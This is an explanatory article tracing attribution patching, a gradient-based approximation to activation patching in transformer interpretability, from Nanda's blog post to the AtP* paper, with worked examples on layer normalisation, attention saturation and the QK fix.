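# Attribution patching from its first blog post to the AtP* paper

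## What is activation patching, and why approximate it?

Attribution patching estimates how much each internal part of a language model contributes to something the model does. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network's components produce its outputs. The method uses gradients to predict the results of activation patching, a slower experiment in which a researcher overwrites one internal value of the model and measures the change in the output. Neel Nanda introduced the approximation in *Attribution Patching*, a blog post on unfinished work from a period at the AI company Anthropic. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) shortened the name to AtP in *AtP*, a Google DeepMind paper that Nanda co-wrote. They examined where the estimate goes wrong and tested a repaired version, AtP*. Both works treat activation patching's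 result as correct and judge the estimate by how close it comes.

### The parts that get patched

The models studied here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Each token position has a running total called the residual stream. It starts as the token's vector, and each layer adds its output to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

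Each layer has an attention half and an MLP half. Attention moves information between positions, using heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer and 144 in all. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. Softmax turns these comparisons into attention weights, which add up to one and determine how much information the head takes from each position. The values carry the information itself. The head averages them using the attention weights, and an output matrix converts the average into a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream.

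The MLP (multilayer perceptron) half works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by another matrix to get back to the stream's width. Each number in the middle is a neuron.

Layer normalisation comes before both halves. It shifts the incoming vector to an average of zero and rescales it to a standard size. The rescaling is nonlinear because it divides by a quantity that depends on the whole vector. Softmax and the neurons' activation function are also nonlinear, so any method that replaces the model with a linear approximation can be inaccurate.

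An activation is the value that any of these parts has when the model runs on a particular prompt. Researchers can patch coarsely, replacing a whole layer at a time, or more finely. Kramár and colleagues work with fine-grained nodes, each of which is one component at one token position, such as a single neuron at the fifth token or one head's query vector at the last token.

### Patching on a pair of prompts

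The usual worked example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification (IOI). The task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". The paper measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.5 makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Researchers still use the task on the same model, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

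Nanda takes that sentence as the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt differs by one word. It is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", and the right answer is "John". Any other information the model needs, such as that the text is English and that a name comes next, is the same in both runs and drops out of the comparison. The metric is always the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

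TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for an open-source interpretability library, carries out the experiment with "shops" in place of "store":

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save all its activations. The logit difference is 3.34.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt. It now favours "John", and the logit difference is −3.20.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one chosen activation with its saved clean value and let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
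4. Record how far the logit difference has moved back towards 3.34.
5. Repeat for the next activation.

The notebook reports the movement as a fraction of the full gap, so 0 means no change and 1 means complete recovery. Nanda warns that a patch that only removed the model's preference between the two names would score about one half, even though it supplied no information about the right name.

Averaged over eight such prompts, the effects were concentrated in a few positions and heads. The notebook first patched the residual stream at every combination of 12 layers and 15 positions, which takes 180 runs. In the early layers, only the position of the repeated name mattered. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final word, "to", and patching the right position recovered nearly all of the clean answer. Patching the 144 heads one at a time then showed that about ten mattered a lot.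 These largely match the most important heads in the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found with much more work, although the quicker method missed a whole category of backup heads.

Patching finds only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Patching with the IOI pair can't show how the model predicts that the next word is a name, because a name comes next in both prompts.

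### Noising and denoising

The notebook copies clean activations into the corrupted run, which is called denoising. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run is called noising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to bring back the right answer, because the run starts out corrupted and only one activation is restored. Noising tests whether a component is necessary, because the answer gets worse only if the model depends on the replaced activation.

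Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. In their toy example, an output depends on components A and B. If the output needs both, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either component is enough, denoising one restores the output, but noising only one does no damage because the other still works.

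Real models contain something close to the either-or case. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three main heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. A small noising effect is therefore weak evidence that a component has no role. Nanda's blog post mostly uses denoising, and Kramár and colleagues use noising, but the gradient approximation works for both.

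### Where the technique came from

The idea behind activation patching is older than the name. Statisticians developed causal mediation analysis to separate the routes by which a cause produces an effect. In a standard example, a drug acts on an illness directly but also gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which also affects the illness. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps, like the aspirin. They changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" and measured how much of the resulting shift between "she" and "he" passed through each component.

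Researchers in a parallel line of work call the operation an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) traces it to *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) and explains it with a network that adds three numbers. In the example, the network runs on 1, 2 and 3, but the value at the location thought to hold the sum of the first two numbers is replaced with the value from the same location when the input is 4, 5 and 6. If that location does hold the sum, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

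In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) called their version of activation patching causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors for a subject such as "Space Needle" instead of writing a second prompt, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle". *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses this method.

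Sources differ on who introduced activation patching. The TransformerLens notebook credits Meng and colleagues, while *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) cites Vig and colleagues. The publication dates support crediting Vig and colleagues, along with the 2020 work on interchange interventions.

### The effect as a formula

For noising, Kramár and colleagues define the intervention effect of a node n on one pair of prompts as:

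I(n) = L(M(clean | do(n ← n(corrupted)))) − L(M(clean))

M is the model, which takes a prompt and returns logits. L is the metric, which reduces the logits to one number. n(corrupted) is node n's value when the model runs on the corrupted prompt. The "do" notation comes from the causality literature and means that the researcher sets the node to that value instead of letting the model compute it. The last term is the metric on the unpatched clean run, so I(n) is the change the patch causes in the metric.

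In a made-up example, the logit difference is 3.3 on the clean prompt and 1.3 after patching, so I(n) is −2. The sign depends on the metric. Kramár and colleagues mostly use the negative log probability of the right token, which rises when a patch makes that token less likely. They average I(n) over prompt pairs and take the absolute value as the node's contribution, because they want to measure the size of a node's effect, not its direction.

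### The cost of patching everything

Each node needs its own forward pass, meaning one complete run of the model from prompt to logits. For 144 heads that is no trouble, but neurons in a large model are another matter. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, as having 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide. Its MLPs are four times as wide as the stream, which gives 32,768 neurons per layer. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens the number of neuron nodes is layers × neurons per layer × positions:

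80 × 32,768 × 1,024 = 2,684,354,560

Kramár and colleagues quote this figure of 2.7 billion. At one forward pass per second, the sweep would take about 85 years for a single pair of prompts. Averaging over a hundred pairs would take a hundred times as long.

Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair to activation patching, because a researcher can patch a head at all positions together and split up only the heads that matter, or start with layers and then go down to heads. Kramár and colleagues likewise say that their work offers no benefit to people who patch large components on short prompts. But in a coarse-to-fine search, a layer can look unimportant because the effects of its parts offset each other. Ranking individual neurons at individual positions in a large model requires a method that takes less compute than one run per node.

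### Gradients and straight-line estimates

The cheaper route starts from a slope. Suppose the metric depended on one activation a through the function f(a) = a². At a = 3 the metric is 9, and its slope there is 2a = 6, so for small moves the metric changes about six times as fast as the activation. A first-order Taylor approximation extends that slope as a straight line:

f(a + d) ≈ f(a) + slope × d

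Here d is the distance that the activation moves. The estimated change in the metric is the slope times d, and no one has to evaluate the function at the new point. How good the estimate is depends on the move:

| Activation moves | Slope at the start | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 3 to 3.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| from 3 to 5 | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| from 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

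The estimate is almost perfect for the short move and off by a quarter for the longer move from the same point. The move from 0 to 4 is the most worrying for anyone searching a model, because the curve is flat at 0, so the estimate is zero even though the true effect is large.

In a real model, the metric has a slope with respect to every activation, and the full list of slopes is the gradient. A backward pass computes the gradient by starting at the metric and working back through the model one operation at a time, multiplying by each operation's slope. For example, if b = 2a and the metric is b², then at a = 1 the value of b is 2 and the metric's slope with respect to b is 4. Its slope with respect to a is 4 × 2 = 8. The calculation for a reuses the slope for b. Because the same reuse happens throughout the network, computing the whole gradient takes only about as much compute as two forward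 passes, by Nanda's estimate.

Training uses backward passes to compute slopes with respect to the model's weights. Attribution patching instead computes slopes with respect to the activations, then multiplies each one by the difference between that activation's values on the two prompts. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, roughly the compute of four forward passes, and gives an estimate for each of the 2.7 billion neuron nodes.

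## What did the original blog post propose and show?

The case for trusting such an estimate rests on patches being small. A good pair of prompts differs in one detail, and a patch carries that detail over in a single activation. Nanda argued that so local a change should have about the same result in a straight-line approximation of the model as in the model itself. He proposed to take the approximation at the corrupted prompt:

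estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient at the corrupted run

The dot means multiplying each number in the first list by its counterpart in the second and adding up the products. Suppose a head's output had only three numbers, (1, 0, 2) on the corrupted prompt and (1.5, −1, 2) on the clean one, and the gradient was (0.4, −0.3, 5). The differences are 0.5, −1 and 0, so the estimate is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.5, which means patching this head should raise the logit difference by about 0.5. The third number has the largest gradient but adds nothing to the estimate because it is the same on both prompts.

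The whole procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save every activation again.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric on the corrupted run, and save the gradient with respect to every activation.
4. For each node, subtract, multiply and add up as above.

The fourth step doesn't run the model at all, so extra nodes cost next to nothing.

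This formula estimates denoising. For noising, Kramár and colleagues take the gradient at the clean run and reverse the subtraction:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient at the clean run

The two versions can give different effect sizes wherever the curve bends. For f(a) = a², the straight-line estimate of the move from 3 to 5 was 12, but the slope at 5 predicts a fall of 20 for the move back, and the true change is 16 in either direction. Evidence about one direction therefore may not apply to the other. On IOI in the open model Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that AtP* did notably worse for denoising than for noising, and they could not satisfactorily explain why. Later work uses both conventions. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), a study of the method's errors, takes the gradient at the corrupted activation, as the post does.

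### The saving in compute

Nanda's worked estimate uses GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small with 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide. At 64 numbers per head, that makes 25 heads in each layer. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching every head at every position takes this many forward passes:

25 × 48 × 100 = 120,000

Attribution patching costs about as much as 4 forward passes, so it is 120,000 / 4 = 30,000 times cheaper.

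The difference is larger for smaller nodes, such as neurons. The same model has 6,400 neurons per layer, and patching each one at each position would take 30.72 million passes, or about 7.7 million times as much compute as the estimate. Checking the 100 highest-ranked heads with real patches takes about 104 passes in total, including the estimate, compared with 120,000 for the full sweep of heads.

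### Why the estimates add up

Linearity also means that attributions can be split and summed. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, which all enter the residual stream at the same point, so the same gradient applies to each. If two heads' outputs change by d₁ and d₂ and the gradient is g, then (d₁ + d₂) · g = d₁ · g + d₂ · g, so the layer's attribution is exactly the sum of its heads' attributions. Likewise, an MLP layer's attribution is the sum over its neurons, and a head's attribution over the whole prompt is the sum over positions. One set of saved numbers therefore gives attributions at all of these levels.

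Attributions can't be added across layers, because later layers take the outputs of earlier ones as input. Suppose a component a feeds a later component b = 2a, and b is the metric. If a goes from 1 on the corrupted prompt to 2 on the clean one, b goes from 2 to 4, so the metric rises by 2. The attribution of a is its change of 1 times a slope of 2, which is 2. The attribution of b is its change of 2 times a slope of 1, which is also 2. Their sum is 4, twice the real change, because both attributions measure the same signal at different points on its way to the output. Nanda therefore allows adding the attributions of heads within layer 7, but not adding the attribution of a head in layer 7 to that of one in layer 8.

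Even within a layer, the real effects of patching components separately may not sum to the effect of patching them together. If either of two heads is enough to restore the right answer, patching both does no more than patching one. The heads' attributions do sum to the layer's attribution, but that total may be a poor estimate of the effect of patching the layer.

### The test on GPT-2 small

Nanda's evidence is a notebook that runs both methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and plots the estimates against the real effects. The estimates were good for the outputs of heads and for the parts inside them: queries, keys, values and attention weights. Splitting the head results by token position made little difference, because each head acts mostly at one source position and one destination. The estimates were also good for the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers, but bad for the first MLP layer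 and the residual stream. Together, the estimates recovered the broad outline of the IOI circuit, and even the poor residual-stream estimates gave a rough idea of where the information was.

Nanda's explanation for the first MLP layer is based on GPT-2's use of the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into logits. As far as he could tell, the first MLP layer compensates by acting as an extra embedding, a second table of token vectors that later layers use in place of the first. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, and the model never receives anything halfway between "John" and "Mary", so a slope measured at one is unlikely to reliably predict the effect of switching to the other.

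This evidence comes from one task on one small model, and IOI depends mainly on heads that move information between positions, the kind of circuit Nanda expected the method to suit. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, repeated the comparison on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models from four families. It measured agreement by correlation, where 1 means that estimates and real effects rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Attribution patching was again weak on the residual stream, but it was also weak on MLP outputs generally. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation for MLP outputs was 0.006. That figure covers all the layers together, so very large errors at a few of them, including the first, might explain much of the low correlation. Even so, the post's favourable result for the later MLP layers may not hold in other models.

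The notebook also showed an unexpected result for the backup heads, which compensate for a damaged name-copying head by adjusting their attention. These adjustments largely cancel out over the full step from corrupted to clean, so activation patching shows little effect. But the function curves sharply between those two points, and its slope at the starting point can be steep. The estimate therefore rates the backup heads as important, possibly with the wrong sign. Nanda was inclined to count this in the method's favour because it reveals heads that activation patching misses, although it is an error if the method is judged by its agreement with activation patching.

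He also tried a version with no corrupted prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by the metric's gradient with respect to that weight, both taken from the clean run. Setting a weight to zero reduces it by its full value, so the product is a linear estimate of how much the metric would fall if that connection were deleted. Helpful connections therefore get positive scores. On IOI, the largest scores picked out many of the important heads at once. Connections with high attention but little influence on the answer scored low because their gradients were small. Without a corrupted prompt, however, the method doesn't cancel out the processing that both prompts would have shared, and the scores seemed to include heads that help the model predict that a name should come next.

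### Why missing a component is worse than flagging one by mistake

Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses and narrow a search before using slower methods. The simplest such use is to rank every node by its estimated effect, then run activation patching on the top-ranked nodes.

In that workflow, a false negative does much more harm than a false positive. When an unimportant node gets a large estimate, checking it takes one forward pass: the researcher patches it, sees little effect and moves on. An important node with a small estimate will be missed unless the researcher also patches the low-ranked nodes, which the estimate is meant to make unnecessary. Getting the order roughly right also matters more than getting the sizes right, since an estimate that is half the true effect does no harm if the node still makes the list.

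Checking the list with real patches can confirm that a head matters on these prompts, but it doesn't show what the head computes or how it works with other heads. For those questions, Nanda pointed to more rigorous tests such as causal scrubbing, a method from the research organisation Redwood Research. It tests a proposed account of a circuit by replacing activations in every way that should make no difference if the account is correct, then measuring whether the behaviour persists. He considered attribution patching badly suited to studying how several components interact, because it varies one activation at a time and holds the rest fixed.

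The post ends by inviting readers to try to break the method, in particular by finding important false negatives. Kramár and colleagues later organised their paper around that problem.

### Where Nanda expected it to fail

In the post, Nanda listed cases where he expected the method to work well or badly, calling them "wild speculations" with limited evidence. Most depend on how far a patch's effect departs from the method's linear approximation. He identified five sources of nonlinearity in a transformer: the attention softmax, the neurons' activation function, the multiplication of values by attention weights, layer normalisation, and the final softmax over the vocabulary.

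His main worry was saturation, where a function is so flat that its slope is close to zero. If a crucial attention weight starts near 0 and the patch moves it to near 1, the estimate is close to zero even though the true effect may be large. A move from 0.3 to 0.7 should cause much less trouble. If the function instead starts on a steep stretch and ends on a flat one, the estimate is too large, but that is only a false positive.

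Attribution patching looked risky for a similar reason on circuits that depend heavily on MLP layers, especially when a few of those layers account for most of the effect. Many MLP layers acting in parallel might be fine. He said he was unsure about individual neurons, and the post reports no experiment on them, although a method that needs less compute would help most there because neurons are so numerous.

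The estimate should get worse as the distance between the patched node and the metric grows, because errors build up as it passes back through more curved functions. A researcher can shorten that distance by measuring something inside the model, such as one neuron's activation or how much attention a head pays to a certain position, and working backwards from there. The choice of metric also affects the curvature. Nanda recommended the logit difference for tasks with two candidate answers, since it is close to a linear function of the final residual stream. He advised against raw probability because it depends exponentially on the logits, so a patch that recovers half of the difference in log probability can appear to have almost no effect.

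Attribution patching can also fail when the metric depends on several features at once. The heads that copy the right name in IOI need both the identity of the repeated name, which arrives through the query, and the positions of the names, which arrive through the keys. Neither is useful alone. As a simple model, let the metric be q × k, where q and k are both 0 on the corrupted prompt and both 1 on the clean one. At the corrupted prompt, the slope with respect to q is k, which is 0, and the slope with respect to k is q, also 0. Both estimated effects are therefore 0, although restoring q and k together would raise the metric to 1.

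Activation patching also fails here, because setting q to 1 while k stays at 0 still gives 0. A better pair of prompts fixes the problem for both methods. In the usual IOI pair, the names in the first clause don't move, so k is 1 in both prompts, the slope with respect to q is 1, and the estimate is exact. If no such pair exists, a researcher who knows k can patch it first and then apply attribution patching to the altered run to find q.

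Nanda used this to defend the method in general, arguing that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails. The argument holds for q × k, but it doesn't cover saturation, where activation patching measures the full effect and only attribution patching misses it. It also doesn't cover the last item on the list, patches that replace a large share of the residual stream, where he particularly suspected layer normalisation.

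### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation divides each vector by its own size, which keeps only its direction. Nanda compares it to projecting a point in the plane onto a circle. Moving the point straight outwards doesn't change its projection, so the slope in that direction is zero. A tiny sideways step barely changes its distance from the centre, so the normalisation acts like division by a constant.

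This is mostly harmless for small patches. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and most of what the residual stream carries is unrelated to the task. The change from patching one head is therefore almost entirely perpendicular to the residual stream vector.

Replacing the whole stream is different, because the patch removes the old vector as well as adding the new one. Removing the old vector moves the stream along that vector's own direction, where the slope is zero, so the estimate misses that part of the change. Suppose the corrupted stream gives a logit difference of −3 and the clean one gives 3, and the two vectors are equally long and at right angles. The true effect is 6, but the estimate is 3 because it includes only the clean vector's contribution.

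Nanda and his colleagues were surprised by the poor results for patches to the residual stream near the last layer. They had expected these to work almost perfectly, since little remains after that point except a linear map to the logits. Nanda suggested treating the size that the vector is divided by as a constant during the backward pass. The forward passes don't change, and the slope along the vector's own direction is no longer zero. In the example above, this gives 3 − (−3) = 6, which is right. He thought the change was reasonable as long as the model doesn't use the division to compute anything that matters, and left open whether models do.

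Kramár and colleagues worked out when freezing should help, using a model that does nothing except normalise:

M(n) = n/|n|

Here |n| is the length of the vector n. They set the clean vector's length to 1 and drew it as the point (1, 0), with the patched vector at (x, y). The true output is (x, y) rescaled to length 1. Ordinary AtP predicts (1, y), since it ignores any movement along the clean vector, and the frozen version predicts (x, y) without rescaling. The error is the distance between the prediction and the truth:

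AtP error = √(2 + y² − 2(x + y²)/√(x² + y²))

frozen error = |√(x² + y²) − 1|

Some cases show how the two differ:

| Patched vector | Change from the clean vector (1, 0) | AtP error | Frozen error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | turns 90 degrees, same length | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.87) | turns 60 degrees, same length | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | moves slightly | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| (0.5, 0) | keeps its direction, halves in length | 0 | 0.5 |

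Freezing is exact whenever the vector's length stays the same, no matter how much its direction changes. Ordinary AtP is exact when only the length changes, and it is more accurate than freezing for most small changes to the vector.

The general rule depends on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Both predictions have the same y, so their accuracy differs only in the x-coordinate. Its true value is the cosine similarity c, while AtP predicts 1 and the frozen version predicts x. When x is below 1, freezing is more accurate if x is greater than 2c − 1. When c lies between 0 and 1/2, 2c − 1 is negative and x is positive, so freezing is always more accurate. When c is above 1/2, which means the angle is under 60 degrees, freezing is often less accurate. Kramár and colleagues set aside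 cases with x above 1, where freezing does worse. Their formulas also imply another exception, for vectors that point backwards and are several times longer than the clean one. At (−10, 0), for example, the frozen error is 9 and the ordinary error is 2.

They concluded that freezing would generally not help with the small nodes in their experiments but probably would with residual streams, and they left testing this to others.

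*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) provides later evidence on this diagnosis. The team replaced the varying denominators in GPT-2 models with fixed numbers, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the models briefly after each replacement so they could adapt. If the varying denominators had caused most of the error in residual-stream estimates, fixing them should have improved the estimates. The team compared three versions of GPT-2 small on 480 IOI prompts: the original, the one without layer normalisation, and a control that had the extra training but kept its normalisation. The estimates were about equally accurate in all three. Relative to the control, the average improvement per layer was −0.026, a slight worsening, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers.

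The toy analysis is consistent with this result. When two vectors have equal length, its formula for the AtP error reduces to 1 − c, which is small if they point in nearly the same direction, as the streams for two prompts that differ by one word may well do. Baroni and colleagues concluded that the limits of attribution patching probably come from other nonlinearities. They tested only one task on a small model, but theirs is the most direct test of the post's explanation, and it is evidence against layer normalisation as the main cause.

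The success of *RelP* is compatible with that. Jafari and colleagues freeze the denominators, as the post suggested, and their method reached a correlation of 0.956 on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. But they also hold the attention weights constant during the backward pass and change how that pass treats the neurons' activation function, so the gain can't be credited to freezing the denominators alone. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same combined approach and takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, as the original post did.

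## Why does attribution patching miss components when attention is saturated?

Saturation, Nanda's main worry, turned out to be a common cause of false negatives. Kramár and colleagues define the failure in terms of the input to a nonlinear function, such as an attention score before the softmax. The estimate fails when this input lies in a flat region of the function on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted prompt. AtP uses the slope at the clean prompt, which is then close to zero even if the patch changes the output a lot.

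If the function's input falls on the same flat stretch for both the clean and corrupted prompts, patching barely changes the function's output, so a small estimate is correct.

Queries and keys are especially exposed because they feed straight into the attention softmax. Values and head outputs enter the calculation after it.

### From softmax to sigmoid

For each query, a head computes one score per position it can attend to. The score is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns the scores a₁, a₂ and so on into weights:

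weight at position t = e^(a_t) / (sum of e^(a_k) over all positions k)

Suppose a patch replaces only the key at position t. For any one query, only a_t changes, so the sum of all the other exponentials stays at some fixed value R. The formula becomes:

weight at t = e^(a_t) / (e^(a_t) + R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a_t − log R)))

This is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its input, a_t − log R, is the log-odds of the weight, log(weight / (1 − weight)), which is 0 when the weight is one half.

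The sigmoid's slope is weight × (1 − weight), which peaks at 0.25 when the weight is one half and shrinks towards zero as the weight approaches 0 or 1. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) use the softmax derivative to explain why gradients on attention scores can also vanish when several positions carry similar values and can replace one another.

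If a head gives one position a weight of 0.9997 on the clean prompt, the log-odds are 8 and the slope of the weight with respect to the score is about 0.000335. If the corrupted key lowers the score by 10, the log-odds fall to −2 and the weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.880. The linear estimate of that change is −10 × 0.000335, or −0.0034, which is about 260 times too small.

Other moves along the same curve show when the error is serious:

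| Log-odds | Weight | True change | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to −2 | 0.9997 to 0.119 | −0.880 | −0.0034 |
| −8 to 2 | 0.0003 to 0.881 | 0.880 | 0.0034 |
| −2 to 8 | 0.119 to 0.9997 | 0.880 | 1.05 |
| −0.85 to 0.85 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 8 to 6 | 0.9997 to 0.9975 | −0.002 | −0.0007 |

The estimate is as unreliable for an attention weight near 0 as for one near 1. When the weight moves from 0.3 to 0.7, a change Nanda had expected to be fairly safe, the estimate is only 11% too low. When the attention score moves from 8 to 6, the relative error is large, but the true change is too small to matter.

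The move from −2 to 8 reverses the main example, and its estimate is within 20% of the true change because the curve is not flat at −2, where the gradient is taken. Noising therefore misses queries and keys whose attention is saturated on the clean prompt, while denoising can miss those whose attention is saturated on the corrupted prompt.

Underestimating a query's effect by a factor of 260 can move it from the top of the ranking to far below the nodes a researcher would check. The same head's output may still rank high, since it comes after the softmax. The researcher would then know that the head matters but could wrongly conclude that its query doesn't.

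### Recomputing the softmax for queries

Activation patching reruns everything after the patched node, while AtP replaces all of it with a linear approximation. The QK fix, named for queries and keys, computes the attention softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it.

For queries, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every head's queries.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save the keys and attention weights. A backward pass then gives the metric's gradient with respect to each attention weight.
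3. Combine the corrupted queries with the clean keys and apply the softmax. The result is the set of weights each head would have if only that one query had changed.
4. Subtract the clean weights from these patched weights, multiply each difference by the gradient on that weight, and add up the products.

As a formula:

estimated effect of a query = sum over positions k of (patched weight at k − clean weight at k) × gradient on weight k

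Step 3 handles all the queries together. Each query has its own softmax, so replacing the query at one position doesn't change the attention weights at any other position in that head. The extra work is about the same as the attention computation in one forward pass.

Here is a made-up case with the same numbers as before. A head at the last word can attend to only two positions, "Mary" and "John". The clean query gives them scores of 8 and 0, so their weights are 0.9997 and 0.0003. The corrupted query, with the same keys, gives scores of 0 and 2, so the weights become 0.119 and 0.881. Let the gradient of the logit difference be 3 for the weight on "Mary" and −1 for the weight on "John". The corrected estimate is:

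(−0.880 × 3) + (0.880 × −1) = −3.52

Ordinary AtP gives −0.013. If the rest of the model were linear, −3.52 would be exactly right.

The formula is ordinary attribution patching applied to the attention weights instead of the query, with the weights' new values computed exactly. Nanda's post had already recommended using the method on attention weights, because the immediate effect of changing one is to scale a value vector, which is a linear operation. But patching the weights directly shows only that it matters where the head attends, not whether the query or a key caused the change. Recomputing the weights with only one query corrupted attributes the change to that query.

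### Keys need a shortcut

Keys need a slightly different method. Every query at the same position or later uses a given key, so the key's estimate has to add up its effects on all of those queries. Running the softmax once with all the corrupted keys would also patch them all together, but the aim is to measure each key's effect separately.

The direct method replaces one key, recomputes the attention weights for every query, and repeats this for each remaining key. A prompt of T tokens has T keys, up to T queries for each key, and up to T weights for each query, so the work grows as O(T³). At 1,024 tokens, T³ is about 1.07 billion for each head, compared with about 1.05 million for T².

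Kramár and colleagues reduced the work to O(T²) by using a property of the softmax. When one score changes, the weights on the other positions keep their proportions to one another. They all grow or shrink by the same factor to make room for the changed weight. The entire change in a query's weights can therefore be written with a single scaling factor s for the patched position t:

s = (change in the weight at t) / (1 − clean weight at t)

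The weight at t changes by s × (1 − its clean weight). Every other weight changes by −s × its own clean weight.

For example, suppose a query's clean weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and patching the first key lowers the first weight to 0.2. The other two weights must now sum to 0.8 and stay in the ratio 3 to 2, so they become 0.48 and 0.32. The scaling factor is −0.3 / 0.5 = −0.6. Multiplying the old second and third weights by 0.6 gives 0.18 and 0.12, which are the correct increases.

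The method also computes the new weight at t without rerunning the softmax, by adding the change in the score to the clean log-odds and applying the sigmoid. One multiplication of all the clean queries with all the corrupted keys gives every changed score, because each score depends on only one key.

What remains is to multiply the changes by the gradients. Let g_t be the gradient on the weight at t, and let b be the average of all the gradients for that query, weighted by the clean attention weights. The query's contribution to the key's estimate is then:

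s × (g_t − b)

The average b is the same for every key, so the method computes it once per query. In the example, if the gradients are 2, 1 and −1, b is 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, and the contribution is −0.6 × (2 − 1.1) = −0.54. Multiplying each of the three changes by its gradient and adding the results gives the same answer, −0.6 + 0.18 − 0.12 = −0.54. Ordinary AtP would give about −0.62, which is reasonably close because a weight of 0.5 is far from saturation.

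Each query–key pair now requires only a few operations. Summing the contributions over queries gives the corrected estimate for the key.

The shortcut is vulnerable to rounding error when attention is saturated, which is the case it was designed for. At a clean weight of 0.9997, the denominator of s is about 0.0003. In the two-position example, patching the first key so that its weight fell to 0.119 would make s about −2,600, while g_t − b would be about 0.0013. A small rounding error in g_t − b would therefore cause a large error in the product. The published algorithm avoids this by working with logarithms of the weights, and it computes the log-odds of the highest-scoring position separately.

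The key correction takes no more compute than the attention part of a forward pass, and the query correction takes about the same. Neither involves the MLP layers, so the whole QK fix takes less compute than two forward passes, however many queries and keys the model has. If AtP takes about as much compute as four forward passes, the corrected version takes less than six.

### The test on Pythia-12B

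Kramár and colleagues looked for the failure in Pythia-12B. Their clean prompt was "City: Barcelona", followed on the next line by "Country:", and the right answer was "Spain". The corrupted prompt replaced "Barcelona" with "Beijing". The nodes were each head's query, key, value and output at each token position.

The team measured every node's true effect with activation patching, then plotted the nodes' true ranks against their AtP ranks. Many nodes with large true effects had poor AtP ranks, especially queries and keys. The team also coloured each query and key by the largest change that patching it caused in any attention weight. Many of these false negatives caused large changes.

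With the QK fix, the plot showed far fewer false negatives. A further plot added GradDrop, the paper's other correction, which deals with effects that cancel out. GradDrop also helped, but most of the improvement on this prompt pair came from the QK fix.

The colours alone are weak evidence of saturation, because they show only that a weight moved a long way. That could also be a move from 0.1 to 0.8 across the steep part of the curve. The improvement after the fix is stronger evidence. The fix changes only how the softmax is handled, so the improvement shows that the linear approximation of the softmax was making attribution patching miss important nodes. It doesn't distinguish saturation from milder curvature, although the worked example suggests that only saturation produces errors large enough to make the method miss a node. The plots cover one model and one pair of short prompts, so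 they can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

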